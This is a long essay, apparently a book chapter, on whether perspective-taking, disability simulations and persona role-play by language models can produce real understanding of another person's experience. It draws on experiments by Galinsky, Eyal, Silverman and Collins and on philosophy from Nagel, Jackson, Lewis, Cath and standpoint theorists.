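### Less stereotyping without more accuracy

Galinsky and Moskowitz ran some of the best-known experiments supporting perspective-taking. In one, 37 undergraduates saw a photograph of an elderly man sitting near a newspaper stand and wrote about a typical day in his life. A third had no further instructions, a third were told to avoid stereotypes, and the rest were told to imagine the day as if they were the man, "looking at the world through his eyes". Raters scored how stereotypical each essay was, from 1 to 9. The average was 6.8 without instructions, 5.4 for those avoiding stereotypes and 4.4 for those taking the man's perspective. The perspective-takers also wrote about him more favourably.

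In a later task, students had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. Those who had tried to suppress the stereotype recognised words that fit it, such as "lonely" and "stubborn", in 451 milliseconds on average, compared with 510 for students given no instructions and 529 for perspective-takers. This suggests that suppressing the stereotype made it come to mind more easily, and that perspective-taking did not.

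The researchers ran a second experiment, with 82 students, to find out why. The students rated themselves on 90 traits, wrote the same kind of essay, and later rated elderly people in general on the same traits. Perspective-takers rated the elderly more like themselves, on both good and bad traits, with an average gap of 1.66 points on a seven-point scale, against 1.91 for students given no instructions. They also rated the elderly as less weak, dull and dependent. This difference in stereotyping was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the gap between students' ratings of themselves and of the elderly. They argue that imagining someone else brings our idea of ourselves to mind, and we then use it in place of the stereotype.

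These experiments are small, but their more basic limitation as evidence about understanding is that nobody asked the man in the photograph about his day. A student could have avoided stereotypes by giving an 80-year-old the daily life of a 20-year-old.

The benefit may also depend on whom people imagine. Jeanine Skorinko's doctoral thesis, *Perspective Taking and Stereotyping*, examined whether it matters how closely the person seems to fit the stereotype. Skorinko and Stacey Sinclair later reported that perspective-taking can increase stereotyping when the person seems to fit it. Perspective-taking can also change how the person doing it behaves. *Perspective takers behave more stereotypically* describes experiments in which people who had imagined being a professor did better on an analytic task, while those who had imagined being a cheerleader did worse. They had taken on a stereotype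 of the person they imagined, and sceptics worry that a model playing a blind man does much the same.

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, directly tested whether perspective-taking makes people judge others more accurately. They first described some of their experiments to 336 people online, and about two thirds predicted that it would. The researchers then ran 25 experiments, telling only some participants in each to take the other person's perspective. In most of the first 15, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or posture, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. In the next nine, they mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner or of someone they had just met.

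Across all 25 experiments, perspective-takers were slightly less accurate than other participants, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). They reported trying harder to adopt the other person's view, as instructed. They also became less egocentric on a test that required them to ignore something they knew but a character in a story did not. This did not make them more accurate, because what they relied on instead of their own perspective was no better.

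Eyal and colleagues give a reason why this can happen. Married couples tend to have similar opinions, so a husband who assumes that his wife agrees with him will often be right. If he stops assuming it, he needs better information to judge her views. The same applies to stereotypes, some of which are partly true. They point out that stereotypes about age are among the more accurate, so the students in the earlier experiments may have become less accurate about the elderly as they stereotyped them less.

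The final experiment compared imagining a partner's view with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, or about half of them. These couples talked without using the scale, so the predictor still had to work out which number the partner would choose. The table gives the average number of exact matches and how many the predictors thought they had achieved.

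| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|
| Had no special instructions | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Participants who imagined their partner's day and those given no instructions did not differ significantly in how many of the partner's answers they predicted exactly. But the imagining group's predictions were, on average, significantly further from the partner's real answers. Participants could not tell how well their method had worked. Those who had imagined the partner's day expected almost as many exact matches as those who had asked about all the statements, but got fewer than half as many.

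People given no instructions also had to predict their partners' answers, so they were thinking about their partners too. The experiments therefore show that deliberately trying harder to imagine another person's view adds nothing to the thinking people already do, but they don't show what would happen if people never considered the other person at all. Eyal and colleagues allow that perspective-taking could remind people to use accurate knowledge they would otherwise have ignored. A politician, for example, might know what voters want but not have been thinking about it. Instructions to imagine another person's feelings seem to make similarly little difference to concern for that person. A meta-analysis found that they do not significantly increase it, though telling people to remain objective reduces it.

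Most of the tasks were also very unlike a call at half past one in the morning. A wife's taste in films is easier to check than a stranger's despair, and the experiments did not focus on people whose lives differ sharply from the imaginer's. There is no obvious reason to expect imagination to work better when those differences are greater, and standpoint theory gives reasons to expect it to work worse.

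Imagining and asking can work together. In *Perspective-taking undermines stereotype maintenance processes*, Todd, Galinsky and Bodenhausen (2012) found that perspective-takers preparing to interview someone looked for more information that might contradict the stereotype. In *Empathy without Simulation*, the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe rejects the idea that empathy is mainly copying another person's experience, and bases a different account on how clinicians describe empathy in their work. Imagining the blind man's night might help the adviser most as a way to think of questions for him. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review by two of the *Perspective Mistaking* researchers, recommends asking as the most widely effective method and concludes that perspective-taking is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

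### Blindfolds, wheelchairs and headsets

Some teachers and charities try to improve on imagination with disability simulations, in which participants do everyday things while blindfolded, wearing earplugs or using a wheelchair. A 1972 study found that travelling around a campus in a wheelchair made students more sensitive to the difficulties of disabled people. Later experiments have found that these exercises can also mislead participants.

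The social psychologist Arielle Silverman, who is blind, and her colleagues randomly assigned sighted students to carry out simple activities with or without a blindfold, with little instruction in how blind people do them. Silverman (2017) reports in *Disability Simulations* that about half of the blindfolded students then thought blind people have trouble living independently in their own homes, compared with about a third of the others. The blindfolded students also expected to take longer to adjust if they became blind themselves. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, attribute the effect to the exercise simulating the initial difficulty of becoming disabled but not the adaptation that follows.

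A blindfolded student cannot find the kettle, but a man who has been blind for six years knows where he put it and has a method for pouring hot water. His real trouble is an inaccessible form, which the student would never come across without using a screen reader. The student may come away more certain that the main difficulty of being blind is avoiding burns.

In *Crip for a day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) tested simulations of several disabilities. In one experiment, 60 students tried to lip-read with earplugs in, collect lunch in a wheelchair and read text printed backwards, a crude imitation of dyslexia. In another, 50 students attempted similar tasks in the laboratory, including reading through goggles that blurred their sight. Afterwards, the students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless than before. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but according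 to the abstract, their attitudes to interacting with disabled people did not improve. Silverman reports that students in the second experiment expected to feel less comfortable with disabled people in future. The researchers compared students' responses before and after the exercise, without a separate comparison group, so the evidence is weaker than in the blindfold experiments, which assigned blindfolds at random.

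The exercises work better when they include teaching. Silverman and colleagues taught students of occupational and physical therapy to move from a chair to a wheelchair, and to make a sandwich using their weaker hand and suitable aids. Afterwards, the students gave higher estimates of how happy and healthy people with those disabilities consider themselves. According to an account from CU-Boulder, where Silverman did the blindfold research, she advised that a better blindness simulation would teach good strategies for adapting, and that friendship with disabled people also helps.

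Virtual reality is meant to make this kind of imagining more convincing. A headset can surround its wearer with a refugee camp, and the film-maker Chris Milk has called the technology "the ultimate empathy machine". Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give this claim mixed support. Martingano, Herrera and Konrath (2021) combined 43 studies and found that virtual reality increased emotional empathy, such as compassion, but not cognitive empathy, the effort to understand another person's point of view. It was also no more effective than cheaper methods, such as reading about people and imagining their experiences. A smaller meta-analysis by Ventura and colleagues (2020) found almost the opposite, an improvement in perspective-taking but not in empathy. Both relied largely on studies that asked participants about their own reactions, which can show that a virtual camp moved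 people but not that they came to understand what refugees think.

### Which of these problems apply to a language model

Several of the failures happen because people project their own experiences and tastes onto others. Thirsty people attribute thirst to hikers, and a student blindfolded for an hour attributes their own helplessness to people who have been blind for years. A language model should not project in this literal sense, because it has never been thirsty, does not lose any skill when a persona prompt tells it that it is blind, and has no taste in films to mistake for its user's.

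A model's Assistant persona may get in the way of its role-play, much as a person's own self can get in the way of imagining someone else's view. If a simulated claimant calmly lists his options and thanks the adviser for listening, those habits may come from the Assistant. Developers can check for this by having one model play many different people and seeing whether the same manner appears in all of them.

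A model's lack of a self could also remove a benefit of perspective-taking. If Galinsky and Moskowitz are right, perspective-taking reduced stereotyping because the students filled the old man's day with parts of their own lives. A model with no life to draw on would have to fill the blind man's night with something else, and the stereotype might be the most readily available material. The model would also lack the protection the married couples had, since they were often right to assume that their partner was like them.

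Goldie's argument applies only in part to a model, because a model has less character of its own to set aside than the adviser does. But a persona prompt states the man's traits as facts for the model to use, whereas Goldie argued that real traits work in the background. A simulated man who keeps mentioning his pride has the right trait, but it doesn't work as it would in a real person. Training a model on the writing of proud people might produce something closer to real pride, since they rarely mention it.

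Eyal and colleagues' central finding was that participants failed even when they became less egocentric, because changing perspective gave them no new information. This limitation does not depend on having a self, so it also applies to persona prompts. Telling a model that it is a 54-year-old blind man gives it only those facts, and everything else has to come from its training.

The exception that the researchers allow for is the strongest reason to think role-play might help a model. A wife who imagines her husband's day can draw only on what she knows of him, and she was probably using most of that already. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing, including blind people's accounts of their own lives, and may make little use of it when it answers as an assistant. Speaking as the blind man could lead the model to use more of those accounts, but it could equally lead it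 to use what novelists and sighted journalists have written about blindness. Perspective-taking prompts, which ask a model to consider a user's view before it answers, also rely on the chance that the model will use relevant knowledge it would otherwise neglect.

The couples who discussed only half the statements made better predictions about that half, but did no better than anyone else on the rest. The researchers had deliberately chosen statements that had little to do with each other, so an answer to one gave little clue to another. If models are similar, a developer who builds a simulation from a long interview with one blind claimant should find it more accurate about the matters he discussed and others closely connected with them, but an interview about his benefits would not help the model predict why he stopped calling his sister back.

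## Whether understanding an experience requires having had it

The husbands and wives who asked each other questions could draw on their own broadly similar lives as well as the answers. A husband who hears that his wife dreads parties knows what she is talking about because he has dreaded something himself. A sceptic can argue that a language model will not understand the man whose claim failed, however many interviews with blind claimants it reads, because it has never felt anything like what he feels. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

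1. Nobody understands a person in distress without knowing what the distress is like.
2. Nobody knows what an experience is like without having had it, or something close to it.
3. A language model has never had such distress or anything close to it, and does not have it while playing a part.
4. Therefore a language model does not come to understand a person in distress by playing one.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks role-play can produce understanding has to reject a premise or show that the argument uses "understand" in more than one sense. The philosophers who have written most about the first two premises were considering people or, in one case, bats.

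### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, asked whether a human could know how the world seems to an animal that navigates by echolocation. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel argued that the person would learn only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. We imagine using material from our own experience, and Nagel thought we could not reach the bat's point of view by adding to that material, subtracting from it or changing it.

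Nagel believed the same kind of gap could separate two people, and thought the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth was inaccessible to him. But he also held that people can often take up another person's point of view, though less well the more that person differs from them. Kind (2021) points out in *Bridging the Divide* that readers tend to forget this and take Nagel to have shown that nobody can know what it is like to be anybody else. The blind man could see until he was 48. He has been tired, lonely and insulted, as his adviser probably has too, and Nagel's argument gives no reason to think that the man's despair is inaccessible to her. A language model may be further from him than a bat is, since a bat at least gets hungry and tired.

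Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary also supports the second premise. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, says that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. He concluded that physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are, is false. Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions behind it. What matters here is the much less controversial claim that Mary could not have known what seeing red was like while she was in the room. According to Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, even most of Jackson's opponents accept this claim, although Paul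 Churchland and Daniel Dennett do not.

A language model resembles Mary before her release, except that Mary can at least see black, white and grey. (People blind from birth, who learn about colour largely from what others say, are the nearest real case.)

Mary's situation also tests the first premise. From inside her room, she can explain why drivers stop at a red light and predict which of two warning signs people will notice sooner. If understanding people means being able to explain and predict what they do, Mary understands people who see red even though she doesn't know what seeing red is like, so the premise is false. The premise is true if understanding people means knowing their experience as they know it, but then it is true only by definition.

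The idea that understanding an experience requires having had it seems more plausible for distress than for colour, because the way despair feels is part of why people in despair act as they do. Someone who thought despair was a kind of strong disappointment could not explain why the blind man has stopped answering his sister's calls. But this person may only be missing an ordinary fact, that despair can make a phone call seem impossible, which they could learn from many memoirs of depression.

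### Facts, abilities and acquaintance

In *What Experience Teaches*, David Lewis (1988) agreed that Mary gains something when she sees red, but said that she gains abilities rather than a new fact. He argued that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. On this view, Mary's library could contain all the facts and still not give her these abilities, just as a complete cycling manual doesn't give its reader the ability to ride.

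The abilities Lewis described are ones people exercise on their own experiences. Somebody who knows what humiliation is like can recognise it when they feel it again and recall something of how it felt. A model might pick out every message in a pile that expresses humiliation, and write a convincing one of its own, without being able to do either of those things. So although abilities are easier to test for than private feelings, a model's success at these tasks wouldn't show that it has the abilities Lewis meant.

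Lewis also thought that lessons could not give anyone these abilities. If you have never smelled a skunk, he wrote, you do not know what it is like, and you never will until you smell one. But Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, notes that Lewis allowed that magic or future neuroscience might put someone in the same physical state as a person who knows the smell, and that they would then know it too. Lewis therefore did not think the second premise was true without exception. Training a language model does not seem to be such an exception, because it does not put the model in the physical state of a person who has felt despair.

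Unlike Lewis, Grzankowski and Tye argue in *What Acquaintance Teaches* that Mary needs to know a fact that answers the question of what seeing red is like, and that this knowledge must be suitably connected to her own acquaintance with red. A model might write that the refusal felt like being called a liar, and blind claimants might agree that this was exactly right. On this view, the model would still not know what the refusal felt like unless it was acquainted with that feeling.

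The philosopher L. A. Paul applies similar reasoning to major events in people's lives. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and they could not have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian. Hearing that the fruit smells of dead rats does not tell you what it is like to taste it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what the person most wants or cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example that can be both. Paul's own examples include having a first child and joining the army, and she mainly asks whether anyone can rationally choose such experiences when they cannot know in advance what they will be like.

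Cath reports that Paul draws a similar conclusion about social position. In Paul's view, a man who has always lived in a rich Western country cannot know what life is like for a poor woman in Ethiopia, and the woman cannot know what his life is like if she has only ever seen her own village.

Kind doubts that anyone can say clearly which experiences are new enough to count. Tasting another strawberry is not a new kind of experience, while tasting a first durian may be. But people who climb Everest often say that it changed their lives in ways they could not have foreseen, even if they had already climbed Kilimanjaro and knew the equipment well. The phrase "something close to it" in the second premise is unclear in the same way. Going blind would be new to the adviser, but having an official disbelieve her might not be, and much of the man's distress that night is about the letter.

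### Gold, silver and bronze

Karl Marlantes wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and for politicians who might send them. If the second premise is true without qualification, Marlantes could not have told these readers what war is like. Cath thinks this conclusion is too harsh. He gives the example of Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has interviewed hundreds of veterans but has never been to war. In one sense she does not know what war is like, but it would be misleading to say that the interviews have taught her nothing about it.

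Cath's explanation begins with the grammar of the word "know". To know where the best coffee is, you have to know, of some place, that the best coffee is there. In the same way, to know what it is like to go to war, you have to know, of some way of feeling w, that w is a way it feels to go to war. People can know this to three standards:

- **Gold:** their idea of w comes from attending to their own experience of war.
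- **Silver:** their idea of w comes from attending to other experiences of their own that resemble war in relevant respects.
- **Bronze:** they know that w is a way it feels to go to war, but their idea of w does not come from any such experience.

Cath illustrates the silver standard with an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has faced badly injured, traumatised and sometimes violent people. By talking to veterans, she might learn which of her own feelings resemble theirs, and use those feelings as a sample of what war is like. The closer the resemblance, the better the silver-standard knowledge. People can also know more or less at the same standard. Of two people who have never fought, one who has studied soldiers' guilt, shame, comradeship and elation knows more about what war is like than one who has studied only their guilt and shame.

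The blind man has gold-standard knowledge of what it was like to hear the letter. The adviser may have silver-standard knowledge if her own employer refused her leave after a bereavement because she seemed to be coping. A colleague who has only read case files has bronze-standard knowledge. A language model could have an enormous amount of bronze-standard knowledge, more than any adviser and perhaps more than any one blind person, who knows only his own refusals at first hand.

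Cath does not decide whether bronze-standard knowledge strictly counts as knowing what an experience is like. In most conversations we would say it does not, but a reviewer could reasonably praise an expert's book for its deep knowledge of what it is like to go to war, even if the expert had never gone.

### Building on other experiences

Kind gives imagination a larger role than Cath does. She describes imaginative scaffolding, in which people add to, subtract from and alter experiences they have had until they reach one they have not had. Nagel thought this process would fail with the bat. Kind argues that it is a skill, and that most people who say they cannot imagine what loving their own child would be like have tried for a few minutes at most, which is too little practice to show that it is impossible.

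Kind shows how far such a skill can go by describing people who are exceptionally good at it. The inventor Nikola Tesla altered and ran machines in his head before drawing them. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, designed more humane cattle-handling equipment by imagining it from a cow's position, and it worked as she had predicted. The origami artist Satoshi Kamiya designed a paper dragon with a thousand scales by imagining it finished and then unfolding it in his mind.

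These people could all test what they had imagined, for example by watching whether cattle walked calmly through a gate. Nobody can check an imagined feeling so directly. Kind's evidence about parental love is much weaker. A few people in her audiences who had seriously tried to imagine it before having children told her that they had turned out to be more or less right. They may well have been, but people can misremember an old expectation so that it fits what happened later. In Eyal and colleagues' study, couples were also confident after imagining a day in their partner's life, but they predicted few of their partner's answers correctly.

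In her later work, Kind defends the more modest claim that understanding a very different life may be extraordinarily difficult but is not impossible in principle. She discusses the philosopher George Yancy's claim that white people "can't or don't" empathise with Black people, while Black people have had to learn how white people think. Kind argues that if Black people can understand white people, a difference of race does not in itself make understanding impossible. She adds that understanding comes in degrees, so it can be deep without being complete, and that good imaginers are likely to be good listeners. Other philosophers consider it arrogant for outsiders to imagine such lives at all. Kind replies that this might be a reason not to try, but it would not show that nobody could succeed.

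Cath and Kind weaken the second premise considerably for people but much less for language models, because silver-standard knowledge and imaginative scaffolding both start from experiences the imaginer has already had. This is true even of Kind's most speculative suggestion, that Mary might work out what red is like from inside her room if colours turn out to have an inner structure as chords do. Trained musicians can imagine how an unfamiliar chord sounds from its notes alone, but they have heard other notes. Something that had never felt anything would have nothing to build on, however skilfully it combined other people's descriptions.

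In *Understanding what it's like to be (dis)privileged*, Nick Wiltsher (2021) argues that people disagree about whether the privileged can understand what it is like to lack their privilege because "understand what it is like" has more than one meaning. It can mean grasping what a particular experience is like, which he thinks privileged people can do, or grasping the general character that disprivileged people's experiences share, which he thinks they cannot. He thinks they can still learn to understand why individual experiences have the character they do, given how privilege works. Wiltsher calls this a skill, and warns that it is hard and uncomfortable for privileged people to acquire, and easy to mistake for knowledge of the general character.

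On this account, the adviser might grasp what it was like for the man to hear that letter, but not the quality that his experiences share with those of other disabled people. She could still come to understand why the line about cooking hurt so much by learning how often officials treat a disabled person's competence as proof that nothing is wrong. A model would have the best chance of acquiring this last kind of understanding, since it involves connecting an experience to its causes. But a model that explained the hurt very well might sound as if it had felt it, so people could mistake its understanding for something deeper.

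### What standpoint theorists claim

Standpoint theorists also connect what people know with the lives they lead, but they focus mainly on knowledge of how society works, not of how experiences feel. The theory has roots in Marxist and feminist thought, and most versions combine three claims.

According to the situated knowledge thesis, people's social position affects what they are able to know. In *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression*, Toole (2019) states the thesis more exactly as the claim that whether a person is in a position to know certain propositions depends partly on facts connected with their social identity that are not facts about evidence or reasoning. For example, a blind claimant finds out in a minute that an appeal form doesn't work with a screen reader, while the officials who commissioned the form may never find out.

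According to the epistemic advantage thesis, marginalised people tend to be better placed to know certain things, especially about their own oppression. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, defines someone as having an advantage on a question if they have more relevant evidence or reason about it more competently. In her example, an able-bodied designer hired to make a city block accessible may be the official expert, but disabled residents are likely to know more about which obstacles matter. Marginalised people also often have to predict how more powerful people will see things, while powerful people seldom have to do the same for them. The advantage is only a tendency, and Toole cites Lidal Dror's observation that oppressed people may themselves believe the ideas that justify their oppression.

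According to the achievement thesis, people have to work for a standpoint rather than acquiring one simply by belonging to a group. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) distinguishes a perspective, which everyone has because of their position in society, from a standpoint, which is a critical awareness of how an unjust social order maintains itself. People usually achieve a standpoint through consciousness-raising, in which they meet, compare their experiences and look for patterns and causes.

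From his own perspective, the blind man knows that the office counted his cooking against him, and he may conclude that he should have kept quiet about it. If he compared letters with thirty other claimants and found that the office had used some small sign of independence against nearly all of them, he would be starting to develop a standpoint. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, stresses that this process also involves questioning marginalised people's own beliefs. A standpoint would give a claimant who had come to think of himself as a scrounger reason to doubt it.

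### Whether an outsider can achieve a standpoint

Some theorists think that only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint. Sharon Crasnow writes that marginalisation is necessary but not sufficient for the advantage a standpoint gives, and Patricia Hill Collins describes Black women's shared "angle of vision" as unavailable to others. Tilton argues that such views lead towards what she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, which holds that socially dominant people cannot escape serious ignorance about forms of oppression they do not suffer. She rejects this thesis as false and as a convenient excuse for not trying to learn.

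Tilton's main evidence is a comparison of two white feminists, Susan Brownmiller and Gerda Lerner. Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape showed how rape serves as a means of social control, but, as the activist and scholar Angela Davis pointed out, it also drew on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Lerner had already criticised that myth in 1972 and explained its connection to the myth that Black women are promiscuous. Tilton accepts that Brownmiller's race helps to explain the mistake, but Lerner's work shows that it did not make the mistake inevitable. Lerner's example is enough to refute the claim that outsiders cannot understand, but it does not show how often they do.

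Toole reaches the same conclusion by comparing consciousness-raising to the training of an expert. A doctor learns to see high blood pressure where a patient sees only a flushed face and a racing heart. Someone with a feminist standpoint may recognise sexual harassment where somebody else sees harmless flirting, even if both know what "sexual harassment" means. Toole concludes that being marginalised is necessary for the head start that experience gives, but neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving a standpoint. Her example also shows that knowing a concept's definition is not enough to recognise instances of it, much as Mancoridis and colleagues found with models that could define a concept but not apply it.

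Other philosophers object to this position. Quill Kukla holds that some advantages, such as a disabled person's knowledge of what is wrong with a building, come only from living in a particular kind of body, and that nobody can fully pass them on by talking. Tilton agrees that such advantages exist, but classes them as part of a perspective because acquiring them takes hardly any work. Liam Kofi Bright objects to the achievement thesis itself, arguing that an elite may already have decided what counts as an achievement. He would define a group's standpoint on a question by how most of its members would vote.

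Mariana Ortega's warning about "loving, knowing ignorance" is the most relevant to language models. She describes white feminists who read and cite women of colour, sincerely care about them, and still misunderstand them. She thinks escaping this ignorance takes real experience with "flesh and blood people", including learning their language and listening to interpretations that differ from one's own. Tilton thinks that Ortega asks for more than most people can manage, and that standpoints come in degrees, so reading, questioning stereotypes and talking to people all bring an outsider closer. But she agrees that conversation lets people check their ideas in a way that reading alone does not. Neither Tilton nor Toole offers a test for who has achieved a standpoint.

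If Tilton and Toole are right, standpoint theory does not support the second premise, because an outsider can achieve a standpoint without having had the experiences that gave rise to it. But the theory does give a reason to doubt persona prompts. Telling a model that it is a 54-year-old blind man assigns it an identity, and standpoint theorists say an identity is not enough for a standpoint. Any standpoint in the model's replies would have to come from its training, perhaps from disabled activists who had worked to achieve that standpoint. The model might then show it just as well when answering as an assistant.

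Standpoint theory also gives reasons why imagination should work less well across social divisions. Outsiders' daily lives give them little evidence about oppression and little incentive to look for more. Tilton adds that the evidence they do get can mislead them, because marginalised people sometimes act out a stereotype when that is safer. A blind claimant who has learned that officials expect him to be helpless may hide how well he cooks. If he also publicly describes himself as helpless, a model may learn about blindness from that performance.

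### If models have no experiences, or nobody knows

If language models have no experiences, the third premise is true. A model then has only bronze-standard knowledge of despair, and longer or more vivid role-play cannot improve on that, because it adds text but no feeling. The model also lacks the abilities that Lewis described, since it has no experiences to remember or recognise. What it writes about despair can still be true, because it learned partly from text by people who have felt despair, and a true description remains true when the model repeats it.

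If nobody knows whether models have experiences, nobody knows whether the third premise is true, so the argument does not establish its conclusion. A sceptic who relies on it can say only that role-play may not give the model such understanding. A company that advertised a chatbot as knowing how its users feel could not support that claim.

Despite this uncertainty, those who claim that a model has silver-standard knowledge of the blind man's despair have more to establish than those who doubt it. The model would need to have experiences, and those experiences would have to resemble despair in relevant ways. Finding that it represents emotions internally would not by itself establish either condition. Nor would its own testimony, because it learned to describe feelings from people who have them.

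### Which kinds of understanding the argument affects

The argument applies most directly to experiential knowledge. If models have no experiences, they cannot have this knowledge at the gold or silver standard, though they can have many true beliefs about what despair is like.

A model may also lack humane understanding, but for a different reason. According to Bailey, such understanding requires feeling but not having had the same experience, so the adviser can have it without ever having been blind. Refuting the second premise would not show that a model with no emotions has it.

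Explanatory understanding does not require having had the experience, because a person can grasp why a refusal hurt someone without ever having been hurt that way. Experience still helps, since people who live with a problem are often the first to notice how its parts connect. Once they explain the connections, other people can learn them, and perhaps a model can too.

Practical understanding does not depend on having had the experience either. If a model predicts that the man will give up on a form with three unlabelled buttons, and tells him how to appeal by telephone instead, he can make his appeal whether or not the model has ever felt anything.

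## Learning what a life is like from language alone

The man whose claim failed lives with blindness, whereas a language model has learned about it mainly from what people have written. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued for decades that outsiders can understand another way of life through language much better than most philosophers suppose, provided they learn the language among people who live that way. His theory is one of the best reasons to think that someone could understand blind people without being blind. Collins is also a firm critic of the idea that language models understand what they write.

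### Collins among the physicists

In 1972 Collins began to study physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. From the mid-1990s he spent ten years going to most of their conferences and emailing them constantly. By the end of those ten years he could discuss their work with them in technical detail, although he had never built a detector or done their calculations. He calls this interactional expertise, which means mastering how a group talks and judges through conversation with its members, without sharing their practice. People who can do the work themselves have contributory expertise.

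*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument that shows what this ability involves. In 2000 Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise far enough. The full detector would be a hundred times longer, which Barish said would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same arrangement for boosting its light as the full detector would need. It had not. Collins then asked whether changing the arrangement could introduce new noise, and Barish answered "Of course", though he considered such noise a routine engineering problem. Collins had identified a difference between the two machines that mattered to the argument, which takes more than remembering jargon.

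Collins thinks outsiders can come to understand a field by talking to its specialists, because specialists learn most of their own field that way. Each physicist on a large project has mastered only one or two practical jobs and understands everyone else's mostly through conversation. An outsider who talks with them for long enough lacks only the one or two practical skills that each physicist has. By the same reasoning, the blind man's adviser could spend years among blind colleagues and learn to judge which appeal forms they would be unable to complete, without using a screen reader.

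Talk does not teach practical skills, and by "understanding" Collins and Evans mean the kind that conversation can test. Somebody must also practise the activity, because if nobody played tennis, there would be no talk about it to learn from.

### A person who has never seen a tennis court

Collins and Evans's strongest version of the idea, the strong interactional hypothesis, holds that a person with the greatest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test that used language alone. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, asks readers to imagine someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth. By talking extensively with tennis players about tennis, this person could in principle come to understand the game as well as someone who had played all their life. They might judge when to approach the net as well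 as any player, even though they could not return a serve.

Collins calls the hypothesis a bold conjecture, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a claim that is worth testing even though it may well be wrong. The original evidence was thin. It came from the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Madeleine, a woman who was blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently, and Collins and Evans admit that Sacks was writing for a different purpose. They also explain that the hypothesis is hard to test because someone who fails may not have had enough conversation, while someone who passes may have learned from something else.

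The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who disagreed with Collins about this from the early 1990s until his death in 2017, held that people cannot understand a practice unless they are skilled at it themselves. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, replies that, if so, no sports coach could be any good without having played at the highest level. But Collins has accepted that some abilities may not develop in the brain without certain experiences in infancy. The hypothesis may therefore hold only for people whose limitations began after birth, which would exclude the tennis expert in his own example.

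### The imitation game

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and his colleagues adapted the party game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. The usual version has four steps.

1. A judge, a genuine member of some group and a pretender sit apart and communicate by typed message. The judge belongs to the group too.
2. The judge makes up questions, typically six to eight, and sends each one to both players.
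3. The genuine member answers honestly, and the pretender answers as a member would.
4. The judge decides which player is which, and explains why.

The pretenders pass if the judges do no better than guessing. The test measures plausibility, but its judges are much harder to fool than the general public.

Collins took a version of this test himself. A gravitational wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to a second physicist. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the real physicist. It helped him that the rules excluded mathematical questions, that nobody asked about personal matters such as his doctoral supervisor, and that the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

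In the experiments with blind people, blind players passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted players passed as blind only 13% of the time. Collins had predicted the direction of this difference, because blind people spend their whole lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people seldom talk with anyone blind. But he and Evans had expected to find where the strong hypothesis failed, and were surprised that even this test did not show it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), which includes work on colour blindness, similarly found that people who were well socialised in a group's language were indistinguishable from full members, while people who were not could be picked out.

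These results seem consistent with the standpoint theorists' view that less powerful people tend to understand the powerful better than the powerful understand them. Collins cites a similar idea from the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, with the example of Black servants who spent their working lives immersed in the world of their white employers. In South Africa, however, researchers using imitation games found that white people understood Black people much better than Black people understood white people. Collins suggests that changing power relations may be part of the reason, but does not claim to have explained the result. On his theory, having less power helps people understand the powerful only when it brings them into the company of powerful people.

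### Crossing a road

In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at a junction with traffic lights and describe their thoughts aloud. Each participant did this once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group.

One blind participant with a guide dog described feeling around for the crossing button, which is seldom in the same place twice. They would then wait until the cars in the nearest lane were going straight, because those cars would shield them from drivers turning left. A sighted participant pretending to be blind also mentioned listening to the traffic, but said much more about the beeps and spoken countdowns at some crossings, the aids a sighted pedestrian is most likely to have noticed.

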